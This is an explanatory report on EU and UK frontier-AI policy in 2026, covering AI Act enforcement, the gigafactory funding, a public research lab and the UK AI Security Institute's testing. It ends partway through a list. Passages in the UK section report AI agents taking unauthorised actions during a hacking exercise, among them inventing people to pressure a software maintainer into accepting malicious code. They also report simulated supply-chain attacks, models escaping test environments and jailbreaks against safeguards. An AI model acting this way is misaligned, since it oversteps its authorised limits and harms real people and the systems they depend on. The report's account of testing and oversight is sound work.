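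Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on copyright and transparency separately. Meta signed none of the Code, but it did sign the White House Accord, which is not backed by any legal duty, so it seems to object less to safety commitments in general than to ones a regulator can use.

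### What the AI Office can do, and has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had four powers over developers of general-purpose models.

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access to the running model and, if necessary, its source code.
3. It can tell a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
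4. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU procedure is much more formal than the one the US Commerce Department used against Fable 5. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires a request for access to a model to state its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. The Commission's *Article 93* allows the AI Office to hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before telling it to act. These steps protect developers from arbitrary treatment but take time. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* describes draft rules that would add interim measures for urgent cases.

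The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

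On 11 September, after the escapes from test environments, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself. By early December, no fine or recall was publicly known.

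A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office can get help from insiders, who may report a developer anonymously, and from companies that build on a model, which may file formal complaints. Members of the public can't use the office's general complaints tool for breaches of the model rules.

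### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its main changes, as finally adopted, were these:

| Part of the AI Act | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Rules start in December 2027 instead of August 2026 | Delay |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules start in August 2028 instead of August 2027 | Delay |
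| Marking of AI-generated content | Systems already on the market get until December 2026 | Short delay |
| Sexual images without consent, and child abuse material | New ban on AI systems that generate them, from December 2026 | Stricter |
| Duties on frontier models | None | Unchanged |
| Code of Practice | Commission can no longer make it binding on all developers | Slightly looser |
| Products that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office becomes the sole supervisor, with some exceptions | Stricter |

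The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delays to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory authorities. Without the delays, companies would have had to follow detailed rules before anyone could tell them how. The change to the Code removes a power that the Commission had never used and leaves the duties in place.

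The last row of the table matters most to frontier developers because it covers chatbots and other products that run on a developer's own model. The package that gave hospitals and banks more time also gave the AI Office more power over the developers of these products. The office can now enter their business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also charge a company that resists up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

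### Does the Act hold European developers back?

The best argument that EU law puts smaller developers at a disadvantage is that documentation, evaluations and lawyers cost them nearly as much as they cost large companies. The same duties are therefore a greater burden for Mistral than for Google. Legislators conceded part of this in the Omnibus preamble, which describes the burden of compliance as heavier than expected.

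But that concession postpones the rules on high-risk uses, which affect frontier developers mainly through their customers. If a bank puts off buying AI because it can't tell what the law requires, the developer loses a sale, and European developers probably depend more than American ones on European customers. This may be the most important way the Act could weaken European capability.

The Act's timing makes it a weak explanation for why Europe has so few frontier developers. American companies were already far ahead when the first duties on models applied in August 2025, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for another year. Investors may have held back in anticipation of the rules, but the Commission's original 2021 proposal did not deal with general-purpose models. American developers still lead even though they must meet the same duties when they sell in the EU.

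The sums involved suggest that a lack of capital and compute holds back European frontier developers more than the cost of complying with the AI Act. If compliance cost a developer $50 million a year, a deliberately high guess, that would be about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent in 2025. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, told the Commission in 2024 that American companies attracted 61% of the world's funding for AI companies and European ones 6%. He also blamed regulation and a fragmented single market that makes it hard for start-ups to grow across borders. Britain is a rough comparison, since it has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

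Other European laws may do more harm than the Act's rules on models. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators was mostly about privacy. Europeans lost access to useful tools, although European developers also had one fewer competitor. The Act may still do harm, and nobody can observe how Europe would have done without it. But repealing the duties on models would not give Mistral the chips or the money to match OpenAI, and the EU's plans to pay for compute are based on much the same diagnosis.

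### How the frontier rules could still loosen

The EU has eased its control over people who use AI in sensitive areas but expanded its role as gatekeeper for frontier models. Its requirements for those models are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU has therefore moved towards intervention in frontier capability, though this could still change without a new law.

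The 10^25 threshold is "currently under review", according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission can change it on its own unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would not necessarily weaken the law, because the category is supposed to cover the most advanced models, and a unit of 36 people can examine a handful of them much better than several dozen. It would loosen the law if the Commission chose the number to keep European developers out of the category.

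Alternatively, the Commission may keep its powers but hesitate to use them. When it announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Nearly every developer the AI Office might fine is also American. Researchers and campaigners have urged the Commission to act early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years". Four of those months had passed by early December.

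## What is the EU building, and how much of it is funded?

Since 2018, the EU and participating countries have shared the cost of supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). EuroHPC originally bought the machines for science, but it has since become the EU's main channel for supplying compute to AI developers. It first added AI chips to public supercomputers and is now planning much larger data centres that companies would build and run.

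### AI factories

An AI factory is a public supercomputer suited to AI, with staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. EuroHPC chose the first seven in December 2024, at sites from Barcelona to Kajaani in Finland. Evertiq's *EU makes a push to boost European AI innovation* puts the investment at €1.5 billion, half of it from EU programmes. Five sites were to get new supercomputers, Barcelona was to upgrade its existing one, and Athens was to use one it was already due to receive.

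The network has grown to 19 factories, plus 13 "antennas" that give other regions access to them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Some are running and others are still under construction. The EU and its member states are building these projects with money they have already committed.

EuroHPC's machines are small by the standards of frontier AI. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany. EuroHPC's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the next generation of sites estimates that JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had about 70 times as much computing power at the end of 2025, and JUPITER also has to serve scientists in other fields.

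### From InvestAI to the sovereignty package

In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from companies. It included €20 billion for "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. She likened the plan to a "CERN for AI", an idea that some European researchers had promoted for years.

CERN is a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that governments own and fund together because its accelerators cost more than any one of them wanted to pay. Supporters of an AI version argue that Europe's AI talent and public money are scattered, and that a joint laboratory could do research that companies neglect and publish the results. But CERN never had to keep up with private competitors that spend many times its budget, and an accelerator stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few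 years. The gigafactories the EU later designed share little with CERN apart from expensive equipment, since companies will own them and sell most of the capacity.

The EU also halved the planned public support for gigafactories from €20 billion to €10 billion before inviting bids, the Czech newspaper e15 reports in *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a wider "tech sovereignty" package. One of its two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, deals with data centres, including their cooling, power use and grid connection, according to Startmag. The Commission wants Europe to have 65 gigawatts of data-centre capacity within a decade, and The National (2026) reports that the plan includes €200 billion of private investment. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Technological sovereignty* gives that sum as the Commission's estimate of what expanding data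 centres will cost by 2036, so it is not a budget.

The package does not aim at self-sufficiency. A text published by the Council of the EU defines technological sovereignty as openness backed by a stronger European base, and adds that it "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling".

### Who pays for a gigafactory

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories. The Commission expects a total investment of about €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from the EU and member states and at least €20 billion from companies. Public authorities promise to buy computing time from a data centre before it is built, rather than giving a grant for its construction. This promise should make it easier for the companies to borrow.

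1. A consortium, with the backing of at least one national government, bids to build and run a site.
2. If it wins, it signs a contract with EuroHPC, finances the site itself and has up to 18 months to get the first chips running.
3. Once the site passes a technical audit, EuroHPC and the participating states start paying for a guaranteed share of its computing time, in instalments over five years.
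4. The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, up to a fixed sum per site. The states at least match this, which brings the public share to 34%.
5. If the next EU budget provides the money, EuroHPC signs further contracts and the consortium expands the site within 12 months.

| | Medium-sized sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
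| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Current deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The first phase uses the €1 billion in the EU's current budget. The EU's other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. With matching money from member states, about €2 billion of the €10 billion is available now. None of it has gone to a gigafactory, because EuroHPC has not yet signed a contract for one.

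The €30 billion total is also hard to reconcile with the 17% limit. To receive the full €5 billion from the EU, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29.4 billion on computing equipment, leaving about €0.6 billion for buildings, grid connections and electricity. Either the sites will cost well over €30 billion, or the public payments will fall short of €10 billion.

### What 34% is worth

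Several would-be bidders complain that the public share is smaller than it sounds. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews, the 34% covers only the AI chips. EuroHPC's rules, however, also cover networking, storage, racks, equipment cooling and essential software, but not buildings, site preparation, staff or electricity.

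EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. Suppose a site costs €5 billion to build, with chips accounting for half and the other eligible equipment for a fifth. These proportions vary between data centres.

- Eligible costs are 70% of €5 billion, or €3.5 billion.
- The public pays 34% of that, or €1.19 billion, which is 24% of the cost of construction.
- If only the chips counted, the public would pay €0.85 billion, or 17%.

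Counting running costs lowers the public share further. Epoch AI's figures for a large American data centre imply yearly operating costs of about 2.4% of the construction cost. At that rate, five years of operation would add €0.6 billion to the total cost and lower the public share from 24% to 21%. The share would probably be lower still in much of Europe, where electricity costs more.

For a large site, a bidder can count on even less, because the EU and the states together firmly commit only €400 million, or 8% of €5 billion. The bidder must still submit a plan for 100,000 chips, though it knows how much public money it will get for only the first 40,000.

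At their minimum size, all seven sites together would start with 220,000 H100 equivalents and grow to 600,000, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. They would divide this capacity among many customers. Public authorities can ask an operator for a single large block of chips to train a big model, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide one. A developer such as Mistral could train a frontier model at a gigafactory if it rented much of the site, but the public money doesn't guarantee that any developer will.

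### A deadline that keeps moving

The Commission planned to open the call in late 2025, but it opened more than half a year late. In October 2026, EuroHPC moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids alone was weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders still had three weeks until the original deadline and companies tend to submit complicated tenders at the last minute.

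EuroHPC then delayed the competitions twice more. On 5 November it postponed the deadline for medium-sized sites to February so that governments could finish their national budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* says this was to give bidders more time to prepare. Both competitions were therefore still open on 3 December, and no winners had been chosen.

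Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called the first of these November delays very regrettable but said governments had asked for it. She hopes projects can start within a year, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. If consortia sign their contracts only in late 2027, the first chips may not be running until 2029. The Commission still officially plans to choose the winners in early 2027.

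Some governments are helping in ways that need no EU money. On 26 November the Portuguese cabinet guaranteed that, if the country's bid wins, it will get a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical capacity. Portugal has also been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, whose own consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander and the telephone company Telefónica.

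An informal call for AI gigafactories in 2025 drew 76 responses covering 60 sites, when Virkkunen had expected four or five. But an expression of interest requires little of a company. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom, one of the most likely German bidders, is considering a joint bid but remains wary of the economics. The Finnish company Nokia and the Nordic operator Telia have joined a consortium that would spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

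### Will anyone rent the chips?

In the interviews that Fakti.bg relays, the bidders' main worry is that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. A Commission official replied that existing infrastructure is already "saturated" with demand, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, which draws on Politico.

The reply isn't very convincing. EuroHPC gives many researchers and start-ups free access to its machines, so a queue for computing time doesn't show how many would pay for it. A stronger argument is that most demand now comes from running models, not training them. A hospital or bank that never trains a model may still want to run one on a European machine.

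Bidders also object to how EuroHPC's rules divide computing time between development tools, which include access to the chips themselves, and ready-made AI services. The split is 50/50 for medium-sized sites and 60/40 for large ones. The same report incorrectly describes it as an equal split between training and use, and puts actual demand at about 30% and 70%. The split applies only to the time that public authorities buy, and they can change it in later contracts, so it seems a minor obstacle.

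American cloud companies could solve the demand problem. EuroHPC's terms let a gigafactory rent large blocks of chips to "anchor customers", including global cloud providers. The services these customers run are exempt from most of the sovereignty conditions, though operators still have to screen who uses the chips. An early contract with Microsoft or Amazon could make a site profitable, but it would leave less capacity for European developers.

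The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC in March to rule out any consortium in which non-European cloud providers hold a dominant position. EuroHPC partly met this request. A company under EU control must lead each consortium, staff working inside the EU must run the critical systems, and a public body must approve any substantial change of ownership. American and British companies can still take part as members or suppliers.

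Public money may also support projects that companies would have built without it. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech infrastructure company, is already building the data centre near Prague that it wants to enter in the competition, and it plans to run the centre even if its bid fails.

### European data centres, American chips

The gigafactories' chips will mostly be American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. A Commission official admitted that suppliers such as Nvidia are "omnipresent", but suggested that others could contribute when the sites next upgrade. After a trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that the consortia can get hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

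Sovereign AI is capability that a country or bloc can keep using and controlling without another state's permission. By that standard the objection is serious, since the US government licenses exports of advanced chips and could refuse licences for Europe. But chips already in European data centres would keep working after a refusal. Fable 5 could disappear overnight only because Anthropic controlled the computers it ran on. A chip embargo would do harm more slowly, as parts failed and the machines fell behind newer ones.

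Europe also has some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, although it needs American components to build the machines.

EuroHPC requires bidders to plan for European-controlled software within four years of a site's opening, but only encourages them to use European chips. The gigafactories could therefore make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies and less exposed to American courts, which can demand data from those companies. They might do little to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

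### A public laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative at a summit in Paris, with the Commission's support. The initiative is much closer to the CERN idea than the gigafactories are.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes two connected organisations. The states are preparing a consortium under EU law to pool computing time on public machines. This consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory, which will recruit researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. The founders are looking for the next breakthrough and don't intend to copy today's chatbots. They want the laboratory to work on models of the physical world, which predict, for example, how a scene changes after an action, and on new training methods and tools for science.

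The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* names them as the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The founders have not disclosed how much of the partners' contribution is cash and how much is computing time and help from engineers.

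The seven states are considering adding 100 million hours of computing time on AI chips each year for five years, but they have not committed to this or named the machines. This would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly half of JUPITER if the chips are H100s.

How much training this allows depends on the chips and on how efficiently researchers use them. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. On those assumptions:

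100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations a year.

That is enough to train about 14 models at the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but not one of the largest models. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used around 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. A run of that size would take the laboratory three and a half years. Developers rarely publish such figures now, but if the largest runs have kept growing about fourfold a year, as they did before, a current one needs more than 3 × 10^27 operations, or over 20 years of the laboratory's public hours. Newer chips might be two or three times as fast, but such a run would still take several years.

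The comparison is a little unfair to the laboratory, which doesn't plan to train one enormous model. Researchers test new methods on smaller models first, and few university teams could get 11,400 chips. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the public computing time would be worth €1 billion over five years, more than the private partners have promised. But if a method works, someone will have to scale it up, and the laboratory's public computing time won't be enough for that.

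The founders also haven't chosen a director or decided the terms on which the laboratory will publish its models and results. They want both open science and new companies, and these goals may conflict when a discovery is valuable. They expect to start operations in the second quarter of 2027.

### Support for Mistral

France has supported Mistral more directly than the EU has. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, owns a stake in the company. It invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023 and again in September 2025, when ASML led a round of €1.7 billion. Bpifrance is also a partner with Mistral, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX in a large data-centre campus planned near Paris. The French armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use Mistral's models.

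Bpifrance's shareholding is a small partial nationalisation that began two years before OpenAI reportedly raised the idea of a public stake with the US government. Bpifrance invested to help the company grow, as a minority investor in rounds that private investors led, while the American proposals are mostly about sharing the gains of companies that are already very large.

At the Paris summit in December, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). They were among eight large companies that promised joint AI projects. These are company pledges, with no public sum attached.

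### A fund to buy shares

On 25 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which would buy stakes in European companies working on AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies. Virkkunen gave a target of €50 billion for the fund and hopes it will help bring total investment to €400–500 billion, according to TelecomTV's *EC preps €50bn sovereign tech equity fund*.

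The EU already invests in young companies, but in smaller amounts than the proposed €50 billion fund would. The European Innovation Council can invest up to €30 million in a company, and the new Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million, according to *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026). The Scaleup fund has €5 billion in total and a private manager, the Swedish investment firm EQT. The proposed fund would make the larger investments for which European companies now often turn to American investors. It could take part in a funding round the size of Mistral's, but it could not finance a competitor to OpenAI, which has been seeking $30 billion in a single round, about half of the fund's target.

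The EU has not earmarked the €50 billion, although some reports say it has. CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum* notes that the sum does not appear in the legal proposal. The proposal, part of a draft law on quantum technology, only empowers the Commission to set up the fund, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to consider it. The Commission wants the fund to operate from 2028, with money from the EU, member states, the European Investment Bank and private investors, but has not settled how much each would pay or whether the fund could borrow.

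The fund's rules on control will matter as much as its size. Unlike the US government when it took its Intel stake, the EU has time to decide in advance who chooses the investments, whether the fund will vote its shares and what happens if an American company wants to buy a business the fund has backed. Virkkunen has indicated only that the fund will start from companies under EU control and those of international partners.

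The fund would draw partly on the same 2028–2034 budget as the €4 billion for expanding the gigafactories. Unless governments agree to a larger budget, the two may have to compete with each other and with farm subsidies, regional aid and defence.

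## Why does the UK test frontier models without a law requiring it?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many people as the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had in August 2026. Unlike the AI Office, it can only ask developers for access to their models. Labour won the 2024 election with a promise to legislate for the most powerful models, but no such bill was before Parliament in early December 2026.

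### A testing body before any rules

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created a frontier AI taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November. Sunak later told the *New York Times* that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", in an article that The Indian Express republished as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

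According to the AI Security Institute, leading developers agreed at the summit to let governments test models before release, and the institute had started doing so by February 2024. But the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute could not get early access to some developers' models despite the agreement, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The institute's first published results, that May, covered five models already on the market. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. The institute then had just over 30 staff in London. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

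The AI Security Institute says it now has £66 million a year and priority use of public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. It recruits people who could work for the developers, and several of its leaders have worked for them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to run OpenAI's governance team. Such hiring gives the government unusual expertise, but the institute depends on the companies it examines for experienced staff as well as models.

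In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told MPs that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still researches whether models behave as intended and whether people can keep control of them. The government announced the change three days after Vice President Vance, speaking in Paris, attacked "hand-wringing about safety", so it was easy to see as a gesture towards Washington.

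### What the testers do

A developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model under a voluntary agreement. The testers measure how far the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, try to break its safeguards, and look for signs that it might manipulate people or evade control. Unlike ordinary customers, they can often switch off some of the developer's filters to find out what the model can do without them.

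After testing a model, the UK's testers tell the developer what they found. In 2025 OpenAI gave them versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent that it had trained not to refuse requests, and let them read the reasoning of the models' safety monitor. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its products and retrained its classifiers in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

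This kind of work seems to improve safeguards without making them secure. The time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

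The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Outsiders cannot always tell which models it has tested. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given it early access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

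### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published Zero Energy, its hardest cyber evaluation so far. Unlike the 32-step simulation that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April, Zero Energy had no planned route. The institute and the American security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the network of a fictional research company for the evaluation, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

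Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separately administered parts, for the company's offices, IT management and research. Its defences included automated security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The AI model started with a computer connected to the network but no company password. It had to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, without hints from the institute.

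| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

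The network was still easier to attack than a well-run company's. No human or AI defenders responded to alarms, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking in from outside. But the models might have done better with a bigger budget or a human expert working with them. The institute therefore considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

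The institute shared the findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publishing them, and the NCSC warned organisations that cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before publication, according to Mynet's *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı*. OpenAI says the institute tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stronger safeguards against misuse. OpenAI alone decided whether those safeguards were good enough for release.

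### An accident during testing

Testing can be dangerous too. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Some AI agents in a hacking exercise had started acting against real people and organisations. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off the developers' cyber filters.

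The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where the instructions were correct.

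The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the beginning of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested the model for unauthorised attacks in scenarios simulated by another AI model, so that no real person was at risk. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

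### The missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the aim that July but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said legislation would follow within a year. The law would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

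The government then put the bill off at least twice. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. In June 2025 ministers postponed the bill by at least another year, in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. The second delay also had a domestic cause, a dispute over whether developers could train models on creative work without permission, which was holding up other legislation.

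By autumn 2026 the government was questioning the need for a bill rather than talking about postponing it. Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that there was no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan's reasons were that Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

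John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thinks this overstates the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right, the argument would cover only models trained in Britain. Nearly all the models the institute tests come from American companies, which train them elsewhere and sell them to British users. Parliament could still pass a law covering these companies, as the EU has.

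Parliamentary committees have pressed for a law. In September, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on 18 November. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to access models or stop a dangerous release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

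Burnham warned MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" where it could improve itself without human direction. The measures in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) include a Cabinet committee on AI and a push for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham promised to pass a cybersecurity bill but did not announce a bill for frontier developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

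### Washington's request

Britain's voluntary access also depends on the American government. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

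On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Later that week Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

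A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But the institute had early access to GPT-6 Astra, and to Fable 5 in the weeks before the export-control dispute of June, so officials probably either tightened their practice in September or had not applied it consistently. The known request was narrower than some later accounts suggest. It covered one foreign tester and two companies, and it delayed access until after an American review, whereas Infosecurity Magazine describes a block on all testing bodies outside the United States. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos 5.1 fits that description, but British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access.

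The administration changed its mind within about three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again share models early with Britain (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited talks with the American government and the developers, some of which took place at a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune, *Build machines that serve us*).

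The test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon was, on its own, weak evidence that the request had ended, because the reports were about OpenAI and Anthropic. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November is better evidence, at least for OpenAI. Narayan did not promise that access would last, and acknowledges in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

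### What ministers offered in October

Narayan used the same speech, on 12 October, to announce a set of security measures. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists them:

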